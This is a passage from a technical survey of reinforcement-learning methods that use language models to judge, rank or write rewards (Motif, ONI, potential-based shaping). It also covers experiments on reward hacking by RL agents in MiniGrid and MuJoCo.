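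*World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) describes DLLM, which brings this kind of goal suggestion into a learned world model. The agent learns the transition function from its own experience, and the language model's hints guide it towards goals while it practises in that model. The language model therefore contributes to the reward but not to the predictions. In Crafter, DLLM outperformed all its baselines after both 1 million and 5 million steps. The baselines included DreamerV3, a world-model method that uses no language, and SPRING, in which a language model chooses the actions. DLLM's results were more robust with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5.

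### Preferences between two events

A yes-or-no verdict can't show that one good event is better than another, and language models are unreliable at picking exact numbers, as the arbitrary torso height in Zeng and colleagues' example showed. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) asked the language model only which of two events was better, then calculated the numerical rewards from many such answers.

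They used NetHack, a dungeon game in which a program generates new levels for every episode and winning takes tens of thousands of steps or more. On 10% to 20% of screens, the game displays a short message such as "The door opens." The researchers collected these messages from agents trained on the game's score and sampled 500,000 pairs. For each pair, Llama 2 70B, an open language model from Meta, first wrote out its knowledge of NetHack and an explanation of the two messages, then answered 1, 2 or "None".

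A small neural network r then learned to give each message a reward that fitted these answers. It used the formula that Zeng and colleagues applied to whole rollouts, known as the Bradley–Terry model, but on single messages a and b and with β equal to 1:

P(a ≻ b) = exp(r(a)) ÷ [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

Training minimises the average of −ln P over the language model's answers. When the answer is "None", the loss is the average of the losses for choosing each message, which is lowest when both messages have the same reward.

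Suppose that the network currently gives "The door opens." a reward of 1.2 and "It's solid stone." a reward of 0.2. The formula gives

P(door ≻ stone) = e^1.2 ÷ (e^1.2 + e^0.2) = 3.32 ÷ 4.54 = 0.73

If the language model picks the door, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. One step of gradient descent applied directly to the two rewards, with a step size of 1 for simplicity, raises the door's reward by 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 to 1.47 and lowers the stone's by the same amount to −0.07. The predicted probability of the door rises from 0.73 to 0.82. If the language model had picked the stone, the loss would have been 1.31 and each reward would have moved by 0.73 in the other direction, so unexpected answers cause the largest corrections.

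If the language model picks the door in nine out of ten such comparisons, the loss is lowest when the rewards differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. The difference therefore reflects how consistently the language model picks one message over the other, which isn't the same as how much more useful one event is than the other. The formula also doesn't determine the zero point, since adding 5 to every reward would leave the probabilities unchanged.

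Before training an agent, Klissarov and colleagues shifted and scaled the rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, set those below the median to zero, and divided the rest by N³, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. A message worth 1.6 the first time it appears therefore earns 0.2 the second time and 0.06 the third. Without this division, agents got stuck in endless loops. The language model's answers favoured handling armour and weapons, which is good strategy in NetHack, but the available actions did not allow it.

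Agents trained with PPO on this reward alone achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both rewards scored higher still. Other tasks gave a reward only for reaching the third or fourth dungeon level. Agents trained on that reward alone, or with random network distillation added, never succeeded, while Motif's agents made substantial progress. On the easier task of reaching the second level, agents trained with random network distillation ended with a higher success rate than Motif's. The hardest task was to find a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on Motif's reward combined with the task's reward succeeded in about 30% of episodes, though mostly through a trick that satisfied the success check without travelling to the Oracle.

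Several further tests suggest that the language model's knowledge contributed to these results. A version that gave every message a reward of 1 was not competitive. On the third-level task, success rose as the language model grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. The judgements also reflected some human norms that the game score does not. Killing the player's pet earns points, and agents trained on the score killed it 99.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% for agents trained on Motif's reward.

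Users can change the agent's aims by changing the prompt. Compared with a prompt that gave no guidance, one that favoured gold led to 106% more gold, and one that favoured combat led to 150% more kills. A prompt that favoured going deeper led to only 17% more descents.

Klissarov and colleagues also tried having the language model play NetHack itself. It made no progress, although they accept that more work on the prompts might have helped. Playing requires turning general knowledge into exact actions at every step, which is harder than recognising a useful event from a description. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) compares the roles of player and judge more broadly. Its NetHack judge uses almost the same prompt as Motif, and the paper also includes a version for judging events while the agent trains.

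### Judging while the agent trains

Motif's stored messages came from agents that had trained on the game score for a billion steps. A generated reward would be most useful for tasks with no reward that an agent can learn from, but such data may not exist for those tasks. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for previously collected data with ONI, a system in which the language model labels messages from the agent's own play during training.

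One computer runs 480 copies of NetHack and trains the policy. It sends new messages to a second computer, where Llama 3.1 8B labels as many as it can, starting with the most recent. The training never waits for an answer. Over 2 billion steps, which took 19 to 20 hours, the language model labelled about 810,000 messages, or one for every 2,500 steps. Zheng and colleagues compared three ways to turn the labels into rewards:

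- **Lookup.** The language model labels each message "helpful" or "unhelpful", and a table stores the answer as 1 or 0. Messages without a label earn 0.
- **Classification.** A small network learns to predict the labels. The reward is 1 if the predicted probability of "helpful" is above 0.5, which lets the network handle messages that the language model never saw.
- **Ranking.** The language model compares pairs of messages, and a network fits rewards to the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, as in Motif.

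Classification matched Motif on the game score and on reaching the third and fourth levels, and did somewhat worse on finding the Oracle. When the agents received no reward from the game, classification beat Motif on three of four measures of progress. Lookup came close to classification, and ranking was no better. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because their agents saw only the early part of NetHack, where the same few messages keep appearing. When they kept only 1% of the labels, the lookup agents did much worse, while the classification agents did about as well as before.

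Other results from the same study make it less clear how much the language model contributed. When Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with Llama 3.1, the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters performed about equally well on the score and Oracle tasks. Larger models had done better in the original Motif experiments, and that advantage may have disappeared because even a small newer model has enough knowledge of NetHack. Zheng and colleagues also built a variant of ELLM that compared each message with a fixed written goal, using word vectors that ignored word order. It needed no language-model queries during training, yet it performed about as well as Motif and ONI on most tasks.

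The simpler variant failed when the goal depended on how its words were combined. Zheng and colleagues gave it two opposite goals, "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and "kill monsters but do not collect gold". The agents behaved almost identically because both goals contain nearly the same words, but ONI's agents concentrated on gold or combat as instructed. On the standard NetHack tasks, then, a good part of the benefit may come from rewarding messages with promising words and discouraging repetition, while more complicated instructions require a language model's understanding.

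### Rewards from a game's manual

All these judges relied on the language model's existing knowledge, with some hints in the prompt. In *Read and Reap the Rewards*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023) instead supplied the knowledge as text from the official manuals of Atari games. Unlike in Branavan and colleagues' Civilization system, pretrained language models processed the manuals before the agent's training began.

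Wu and colleagues split the work into two stages because the manuals were too long for the language models they used. First, RoBERTa, a language model trained to find answers within a passage, answered general questions such as "What is the objective of the game?" and a question about what happens when the player hits each important object. Macaw, a larger question-answering model, then took those answers as input and answered yes or no to a question such as "Should you hit a ghost if you want to win?" During play, whenever the agent touched the object, it received +5 if Macaw had answered yes and −5 if it had answered no.

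Macaw sometimes had to combine separate facts. For example, the manual for Skiing states that a skier who hits a tree loses time and that the fastest skier wins, but it doesn't say outright that trees are bad for the result.

Wu and colleagues made Tennis, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout harder by withholding the score until the end of each game. Averaged over three seeds, the manual raised PPO's score from −23 to −8.1 in Tennis, from 200 to 284 in Ms. Pac-Man, and from 1.9 to 10.2 in Breakout. Results with A2C, an older algorithm, are less clear. One table shows its Breakout score rising from 2 to 14, but another, averaged over three seeds, shows it falling from 2.1 to −4.5. Breakout never takes points away, so the negative score is probably a mistake. Text from Wikipedia worked as well as the official manuals. When the agents received the normal score throughout the game, the manual sped up learning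 but did not improve the final result.

A fixed reward for each object captures a manual only crudely. In Ms. Pac-Man, ghosts are dangerous until the player eats an energy pill, after which they are worth points, but this system gives the same reward for touching a ghost in both cases. The system also has to know where the objects are. For these three games, the researchers read the positions from the simulator's memory. The system worked from the screen image only in Skiing, where it sometimes merged the skier and a tree into one object, so the agent missed its penalty. Even so, the Skiing agent did 60% better than random play. The best existing agent performed much better, but it had used 80 billion frames, far more than this one.

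### The cost of a judgement, and when it is worth paying

The cost of judgement depends mainly on how often the language model has to answer.

| Method | Language-model queries | Work at each step of training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | A few to several hundred, before or between training runs | Simple arithmetic |
| Kwon and colleagues | Up to one per episode | None until the episode ends |
| ELLM | Up to one per step | A query or a stored answer, and a comparison of vectors |
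| Motif | 500,000 before training | A small network |
| ONI | About one per 2,500 steps | A table lookup or a small network |
| Wu and colleagues | A few per object, before training | A check for contact between objects |

Du and colleagues put the time for one query at 0.02 seconds. Without stored answers, the queries for a Crafter run of 5 million steps would have taken 27 hours and cost thousands of dollars. At the same speed, the 2 billion steps of an ONI run would take about 460 days. Du and colleagues avoided most of the time and expense by saving every answer and reusing it whenever the same description came up, so their later runs made almost no queries. This works in Crafter because its captions are short lists of object types that often repeat, but it would help much less if nearly every description were new.

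Motif makes all its language-model queries before it trains an agent. If each of its 500,000 comparisons takes 200 tokens, the total is 100 million, about 150 times the 663,000 that Sun and colleagues measured for Eureka. However, one Eureka search can involve 80 training runs, while Motif fits its reward once and can use it for any number of agents. Which method needs less compute overall depends on whether training an agent takes more compute than querying the language model.

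Zheng and colleagues argue that reward code needs a state with interpretable variables, and that it is unclear how code could handle images or free text. This argument seems weaker for NetHack, because their lookup table is in effect a list of messages, each labelled 0 or 1, and a language model could perhaps have written a short program that rewards any message beginning with "You kill". They did not test ONI against such a program. In Crafter and Housekeep, the captions came from the simulator's internal state, so a reward program could have read the same information directly.

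A language model's judgement is hardest to replace when the user can recognise good behaviour but can't define it, as with the polite negotiators, or when events come in too many forms for anyone to list. Even in these cases, the model needs a description it can read. NetHack provides one, but most environments don't. Du and colleagues trained a captioner for Crafter on 847 human descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. Their agents did fairly well with it, though worse than with the simulator's captions, and were sometimes rewarded for things they had not done. The researchers warn that in some environments, training a captioner may take more effort than writing the reward function by hand.

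## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Researchers knew long before language models that added rewards can change which policy is best. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for riding towards the goal but not penalising it for riding away. The agent learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) quotes this case in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the standard remedy, a theorem about potential-based shaping.

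### The theorem and the key loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the theorem. A designer picks any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and adds this to the reward for each step:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The new reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the original for any Φ, however poor. Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form changes the optimal policy in at least one environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens this second result by showing that only potentials are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies, even if the designer needs that guarantee for a much smaller set of transition functions.

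The DoorKey loophole shows how much the form of a shaping reward matters. An agent that earns 0.2 per pick-up can keep dropping the key and picking it up again, and without a time limit its undiscounted total reward would grow forever. With γ = 0.99 and 100 steps, the loop adds about 6.4 to the return, far more than the goal reward.

Now let Φ be 1 when the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise:

| Event | Bonus of 0.2 per pick-up | Potential-based reward |
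|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key | +0.2 | 0.99 × 1 − 0 = +0.99 |
| Taking a step with the key in hand | 0 | 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01 |
| Dropping the key | 0 | 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1 |
| One pick-up followed by one drop | +0.2 | −0.01 |

The −0.01 in the last row is an undiscounted sum. In the return, the drop comes one step later and is multiplied by 0.99, so the loop contributes 0.99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0. The loop also delays the agent, which lowers its discounted reward for reaching the goal.

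### Why the potentials cancel

The same cancellation happens along any trajectory. If an episode passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the return with shaping is

G′ = Σ γᵗ[rₜ + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)], for t from 0 to n − 1

Every state between the first and the last contributes its potential twice. State s₁, for example, adds γΦ(s₁) on the step into it and subtracts γΦ(s₁) on the step out of it. Only the two ends remain:

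G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because the episode starts in s₀ whatever the agent does. If the episode never ends, the other term disappears because γⁿ shrinks towards zero. But most training episodes end, and the agent's actions determine where.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example where this leftover term changes the best policy. The agent chooses between two final states. The first has reward 0 and potential 1,000, and the second has reward 100 and potential 10. Starting from a state of potential 0, the agent earns 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, even though that state has no real reward. Grześ fixes this by setting Φ to zero at whatever state ends the trajectory, including a state where a time limit ends the episode. The same state can keep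 its usual potential in trajectories that continue past it.

Programmers can easily overlook the time limit. Suppose the DoorKey code sets Φ to zero at the goal but not at the cut-off after 100 steps. An agent that picks up the key and waits then keeps a leftover shaping reward of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. Reaching the goal at step 80 is worth 0.13, so the agent gets more reward by waiting than by finishing that late.

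When the code handles both endings correctly, shaping adds nothing to the DoorKey return. An agent that picks up the key at step 10 and reaches the goal at step 80 gets a discounted 0.90 for the pick-up, loses 0.45 in small amounts while carrying the key, and loses another 0.45 on arrival. Shaping helps because it gives a reward early. An agent that has never reached the goal still receives +0.99 immediately after picking up the key, so it has a reason to pick it up again.

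*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) covers algorithms that learn Q-values, which are estimates of the return from taking a given action in a given state. It shows that a learner whose initial Q-values include the potential Φ makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. A potential is therefore a first guess at how promising each state is, which experience can later correct. Klassen notes that the ideal guess is the return an optimal policy would get from that state.

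### Potentials from code, preferences and goals

A language model can supply such a guess in any of the forms that earlier systems used for rewards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge*, compared three of them. They wanted knowledge about a whole environment, so that one set of queries could help with many tasks. An agent first explored without a goal, using random network distillation, and a captioner turned its recorded steps into text. The language model then commented on samples of this text without knowing which tasks would follow:

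- **Code.** The language model writes a Python function that scores the current observation, taking into account up to five earlier steps. It revises the function over 20 rounds after seeing the scores on sample trajectories, with no training runs in between.
- **Preferences.** The language model picks the better of two five-step segments. A network learns potentials that fit these choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
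- **Goals.** The language model lists goals that suit each recorded situation. During training, a program finds the three recorded situations most similar to the agent's recent history. Φ is the highest cosine similarity between that history and any of their goals.

The code and preference potentials depend on recent history as well as the current state. They still cancel, whatever their values, as long as the program uses the same value for each moment of an episode on the step into it and the step out of it. Zhang and colleagues' derivation treats the episode as endless, so it doesn't include the leftover term that Grześ identified.

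They trained PPO agents on BabyAI tasks, which are MiniGrid tasks such as "go to the red ball", and enlarged the maps from the usual 5–8 cells a side to 20–30. Over five runs per task, agents with any of the three potentials generally learned faster than agents rewarded for novelty, including those using two methods that measure novelty in text descriptions. The exploration data came from tasks without keys or purple objects as targets, but the agents with potentials kept their advantage when they had to find those. When the task was to visit two objects in order, the agents with potentials learned it, while the baselines almost never succeeded.

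In Crafter, the preference and goal potentials sped up learning on most of the single-achievement tasks, particularly crafting ones such as making a wooden pickaxe. The researchers left out the code version because Crafter's observations are images. The code version was the least stable on new types of BabyAI task and the most sensitive to the choice of language model. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 could not write valid code, but its preferences and goals worked almost as well as those from GPT models.

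Zhang and colleagues report that their agents also performed well compared with Motif and ELLM, which add rewards directly. Those methods use different prompts and data too, so the comparison doesn't show how much the potential-based form contributed.

### Potentials from a plan

An agent that has completed more of a plan is probably closer to success, so a plan can serve as a measure of progress. In *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) asked language models for plans at two levels of detail.

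Bhambri and colleagues asked four language models to plan every move in three small MiniGrid tasks, including DoorKey on a 5×5 grid. The prompt described the grid in words and assumed that each move would work as intended. Two models found a valid plan for an empty room, but none solved the other tasks. The researchers then added a verifier, a program that checks moves against the environment's rules. After each impossible move, it listed the possible moves and prompted the model again. With this help, GPT-3.5 solved DoorKey in about 15 moves on average, but GPT-4o, Claude Haiku and Llama 3 8B still failed, often because they repeated legal moves that made no progress.

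The method assigned a potential to each state and action in the finished plan, using a variant of the theorem that lets Φ depend on the action. PPO and A2C agents with a complete plan learned faster than agents without one, most clearly in DoorKey, but incomplete plans did not help. PPO can solve DoorKey at this size without shaping, so shaping there only speeds up learning.

For three longer tasks, the language models only had to put sub-goals such as "get the key", "open the door" and "charge the battery" in order. The prompt listed what each sub-goal required and changed. Claude Haiku found every sub-goal in all three tasks without a verifier, and adding the verifier made some models' plans worse. Φ was the number of sub-goals completed. Agents trained with Q-learning did far better with a complete plan, and even a plan with one sub-goal was better than none.

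General knowledge covers the order of sub-goals but not a robot's position after 15 moves. The verifier for individual moves weakens the case for using a language model, because whoever writes the verifier must already know most of the transition function and could run an ordinary search algorithm on it. Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional planner could find the sub-goal plans too, but argue that language models apply to a wider range of problems.

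Their formula for sub-goals also departs slightly from the theorem. They write it as Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the γ, although they train with γ = 0.99. The agent therefore earns an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′), or 0.01 per step for each sub-goal it has already completed, which gives it a small incentive to linger. Their agents still learned well, but the theorem's guarantee no longer strictly applies.

### Language-model heuristics in Q-learning

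If a potential works like an initial estimate of the Q-values, a language model could also supply those estimates directly. In *Enhancing Q-Learning with Large Language Model Heuristics*, Wu (2024) has GPT-4 write a program that returns a few examples, each with a state, an action and a guessed Q-value. The learner is a version of TD3, a Q-learning method for continuous actions. It fits its value network to the guesses before training, then learns from the environment's own reward.

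With only two to four guesses per task, this method learned faster than plain TD3 on all eight simulated control tasks, and faster than all four standard algorithms on seven. Learning speed here is the number of steps needed to reach 80% of peak performance, averaged over ten runs. The method took 269,000 steps on Hopper, a one-legged robot, compared with 474,000 for TD3, but it saved only about a tenth of the steps on several other tasks. It was also the only method to reach the threshold on a task where a car must build momentum to climb a hill.

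Wu's guarantee differs from the shaping theorem. The guesses don't change the reward, so they can't change which policy is optimal. Wu proves that the Q-values converge to the best ones for the transitions the agent has collected, so they can still miss the best route if the agent never tries it. Ng and colleagues' theorem covers the real environment but doesn't guarantee that learning converges. Wu's bound on the number of samples depends on the number of states, which is infinite in the continuous tasks used for the experiments.

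Wu also tested whether an agent could recover from bad advice while learning to swing a pendulum upright. The advice favoured letting the pendulum hang still. The agent recovered whether it received the advice at the start, during training, after convergence or every 10,000 steps, while an agent with an ordinary shaping reward did not. This is encouraging, but Wu tested only one simple task and did not compare the method with potential-based shaping.

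### Where the guarantee stops

Even a perfect potential can fail to speed up learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a Q-learning agent the ideal potential for crossing a 25×25 grid. Under that potential, the best action in each state earns zero and every other action earns less. When all the Q-values started at 1, each action the agent tried looked worse than the ones it had not tried, so it had to try them all. When they started at −1, the agent tended to repeat whichever poor action it tried first. Neither agent converged within 100,000 steps, while an agent whose Q-values started at zero converged quickly.

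Adding a constant to Φ causes similar trouble. Suppose an agent is 100 steps from its goal and γ is 0.99. If Φ is minus the distance, a step towards the goal earns +1.99 and a step away earns +0.01. If Φ is 1,000 minus the distance, the same steps earn −8.01 and −9.99, and the step into the goal, where Φ has to be zero, earns −999. Both versions rank the states identically, and a task description gives a language model no reason to prefer either. Müller and Kudenko choose the constant to match the initial Q-values and the task's usual reward, but warn that this can distort the final step of an episode.

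A wrong potential can do more damage. If Φ were 1 before the pick-up and 0 afterwards, a DoorKey agent would lose 1 for taking the key and only 0.01 per step for leaving it alone, so it would first learn to avoid the key. With enough exploration it could still discover that the key leads to the goal, but a run of 3,000 episodes might end before then. The theorem shows that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, and Klassen notes that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too, but neither result guarantees that an agent will learn such a policy before training stops.

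The potential-based form can still matter within an ordinary training run. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) converted exploration bonuses into potential-based rewards and tested them in DoorKey and a cliff-walking task. The conversion stopped agents from settling on a suboptimal policy and could speed up training.

Potential-based shaping also preserves the original reward's mistakes. If the trick that Motif's agents used on NetHack's Oracle task was the best policy under the task's reward, it would still be the best after shaping. Eureka and Text2Reward generate the entire reward function, so there may be no original reward to preserve.

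Most generated reward code does not have the potential-based form. Wang and colleagues say their own reward functions do not, since they can include penalties for standing still and do not enforce the discount factor. Bonuses at every step are the most obvious danger, but a single bonus can also change the best policy. In a hypothetical version of DoorKey with a gap in the wall, the agent can reach the goal in 20 steps without the key, or in 25 steps if it collects the key at step 10. With 100 steps allowed, the direct route returns 0.67 and the detour 0.60. A one-time bonus of 0.2 for the key raises the detour's return to 0.78, above that of the direct route. A training script can prevent this by using the language model only to write Φ, then calculating the shaping reward itself and setting the final potential to zero.

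## How generated rewards go wrong and how errors are caught

Most generated reward functions come with no guarantee that the policy earning the most reward is also the best at the task. An agent can therefore earn more of the generated reward while getting worse at the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

### Two rewards that disagree

Skalse and colleagues gave reward hacking a formal definition in 2022, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it before extending the idea to errors in transition functions. Let R be the intended reward function and R′ the one that the agent trains on. J(π) is the expected return of policy π, with a subscript for the reward function in use. R and R′ are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

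J_R(π) > J_R(π′) and J_R′(π′) > J_R′(π)

The two reward functions rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders, so an agent that moves from π to π′ gains training reward but gets worse at the real task.

Skalse and colleagues proved that on a rich enough set of policies, nearly every pair of reward functions is hackable. A set is rich enough if it contains some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it. On such a set, a training reward is safe only if it is equivalent to the intended reward, meaning that it ranks all the policies in the same order, or trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return, so the agent can learn nothing from it.

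This happens because a return is a weighted sum:

J_R(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

Here F(s, a) is the discounted number of times that π takes action a in state s, and the rewards are the weights. Suppose the intended reward is 1 for reaching a goal, and the training reward adds 0.02 for every forward step. Ignoring discounting, a small policy change that causes one more failure per 100 episodes lowers the average return by 0.01 under both rewards. If the same change adds one forward step per episode, it also raises the training return by 0.02, so the training return rises by 0.01 overall while the intended return falls by 0.01. If an agent can adjust all its action probabilities, some change of this kind is available unless the two reward functions rank all policy changes the same way, as they do when they differ only by potential-based shaping.

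Skalse and colleagues also proved that for any finite set of policies, some training reward is safe without being trivial or equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds that this holds only if the policies' visit counts F do not all lie on one straight line. But a neural network adjusts its probabilities continuously, so the finite case is of little help in practice.

The theorem covers only the order in which a reward ranks policies, not the harm a wrong order causes. A training reward that ranks two policies in the wrong order is equally hackable whether their success rates are 97.6% and 97.5% or 97.6% and 5%. Even when such a pair exists, training does not necessarily lead the agent from the better policy to the worse one. The hand-written DoorKey bonuses are almost certainly hackable in this sense, yet the agents trained on them reached 100% success. Experiments are needed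 to measure how much damage generated rewards do.

### Thirteen tasks

Wang and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments. They used nine MiniGrid tasks and four tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. In two of the MuJoCo tasks, an arm reaches for a target, and in the other two, a robot runs or hops. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, wrote the reward functions, and PPO trained the agents.

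In the one-shot condition, Haiku wrote a function from a short prompt and the agent trained on it. In the revised condition, the function first went through up to three rounds of testing. Each round began with a short training run, called a probe run, which lasted 500 episodes on MiniGrid. A script then compared the agent's average reward with its success rate and issued a warning if the pattern looked suspicious. Haiku received its old code, both figures, any warnings and a list of common mistakes, and wrote a new version. Testing stopped early if success in the probe run reached 95%. A new agent then trained from scratch on the final function.

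| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Revised | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
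| MultiRoom | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| Reacher | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| FetchReach | 6.5% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 8.0% |
| HalfCheetah (return) | 1,864 | 2,190 | 2,215 | 2,287 |
| Hopper (return) | 453 | 485 | 472 | 462 |

The figures are averages over the last 100 episodes and ten random seeds, except for the revised rewards on HalfCheetah and Hopper, which have six seeds. Those two tasks have no success test, and their "no shaping" column uses the simulator's default reward.

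On DoorKey 8×8, the one-shot average of 58.3% has a standard deviation of 47.3 points, so most runs ended near 0% or near 100%. Every seed had its own reward function, so the spread could have come from the functions or from the training. To find out which, Wang and colleagues trained agents on five functions with five seeds each. The choice of function accounted for 96% of the variance (95% interval 66% to 100%). For this task, then, a one-shot reward was usually either good or useless, and retraining with a new seed would rarely have helped a bad one.

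Generated rewards also lowered performance on some tasks. In LavaGap, where the agent has to get past a strip of lava through a gap, one-shot rewards cut success from 64.4% to 38.2%, and revision recovered only part of the loss. In FourRooms, every kind of added reward lowered performance, including the hand-written one. Agents already solved both tasks fairly often without added rewards, so the rewards had less room to help and could still mislead them. In BlockedUnlockPickup and MultiRoom, by contrast, agents succeeded at most 1% of the time with any reward.

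The revised condition had up to 1,500 extra episodes from the probe runs, but these do not explain its results. With the same total number of episodes, DoorKey 8×8 agents reached 4.7% without shaping and 57.9% with one-shot rewards.

### Walking in circles for reward

Wang and colleagues read the one-shot functions and found two recurring faults. Some functions misused the environment's interface, for example by using wrong action numbers or variables that did not exist. Others had reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. They also found a few functions whose bonuses were too small to guide exploration, though these were hard to tell apart from ordinary training failures.

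One function for DoorKey 8×8 gave 0.02 for every forward step. Its agent collected a high total reward by walking in circles and completed the task in only about 5% of episodes. The number looks harmless beside a goal reward of up to 1, but a reward b on every step of an endless episode has a discounted value of

b + γb + γ²b + … = b ÷ (1 − γ) = 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 2

when γ is 0.99. That is at least twice what the goal is worth.

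A time limit and some turning reduce the figure but don't remove the problem. Suppose an episode can last 200 steps and the agent is in front of the goal after 20. Stepping onto the goal gives a reward of 0.91 and ends the episode, while walking forward for the other 180 steps would be worth 1.67. An agent that circles a 3×3 block makes eight forward moves and four turns per lap, which lowers the value to about 1.11, still more than 0.91. At this γ, a per-step bonus must be under 0.01 for its discounted total to stay below a goal reward of 1 in every case.

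The standard remedy is to measure success separately from the training reward. The agent's reward curve rises as it learns to circle, so anyone watching only that curve would think training was going well. The script in Wang and colleagues' study raised its reward-hacking warning when the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. However, an agent that could see the step count would earn the most reward by circling until just before the time limit and then stepping onto the goal, which would give it a perfect success rate. Recording the time taken would reveal the circling.

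Checking rewards on old rollouts might not have caught the fault either. CARD, the screening method of Sun and colleagues, compares average reward per step. Under the flooded reward, a successful run of 30 steps with 18 forward moves averages about 0.04, while circling averages 0.013, so the reward function passes. But the agent maximises the discounted sum of rewards, which is larger for circling because that run lasts longer.

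Revising a reward function after a probe run can fix flooding, as in one of Wang and colleagues' DoorKey runs. Haiku's first function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 per step for holding the key. The probe agent succeeded in 29% of episodes. Haiku replaced the holding bonus with one for getting further across the grid, which raised success in the next probe run to 67%. Larger bonuses and more rewards for exploring raised it to 78%. In the last version, Haiku removed the continuous exploration bonuses and added a penalty for going 60 steps without progress. The agent trained fully on this function reached 99%.

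Interface errors are easier to fix. When the researchers later listed every action number, observation code and available variable in the prompt, all the accepted functions passed an automatic check for invalid actions and undocumented variables. The errors came from gaps in the earlier prompt at least as much as from the language model.

### What the diagnosis contributed

The jump from 58.3% to 97.6% combines several changes, since the revised condition had more attempts, measurements from the probe runs, warnings and a list of mistakes to avoid. Wang and colleagues took some of these away to see what mattered:

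| What Haiku received | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, no revision | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Old code and measurements only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Old code, measurements and list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| All of these and the warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Telling the language model only that the results were poor helped little, and on KeyCorridor the average was lower than with no revision. The fixed list of mistakes recovered much of the difference. The further gain from adding the warnings is within the margin of error on both tasks. On DoorKey, that gain comes largely from one seed, which ended at 1% without the warnings and 100% with them.

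In that list, the researchers told Haiku not to add per-step bonuses, explained that MiniGrid's action 0 turns left and action 2 moves forward, and suggested tracking the agent's position. Some of the improvement attributed to diagnosis therefore came from their knowledge of this family of tasks.

Wang and colleagues ran a fairer test by putting the same advice, including the full interface description and general design advice, into the first prompt. They then compared the first function with its revised version for three language models: Haiku, the much stronger Claude Opus 5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each pair shared a starting function and training seed.

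| Language model | Task | First function | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey 8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. The test had little power, so this doesn't show that revision is useless. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four of the ten seeds improved and six stayed the same. The probability that four changes would all go in the same direction by chance is 2 in 16, or 0.125, and multiplying by six for the six comparisons gives the reported value of 0.75. Four improvements could therefore not have reached significance, however large they were. A better first prompt clearly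 raised the starting point on DoorKey, from 58.3% to 79.2% with the same language model, and left less for revision to repair.

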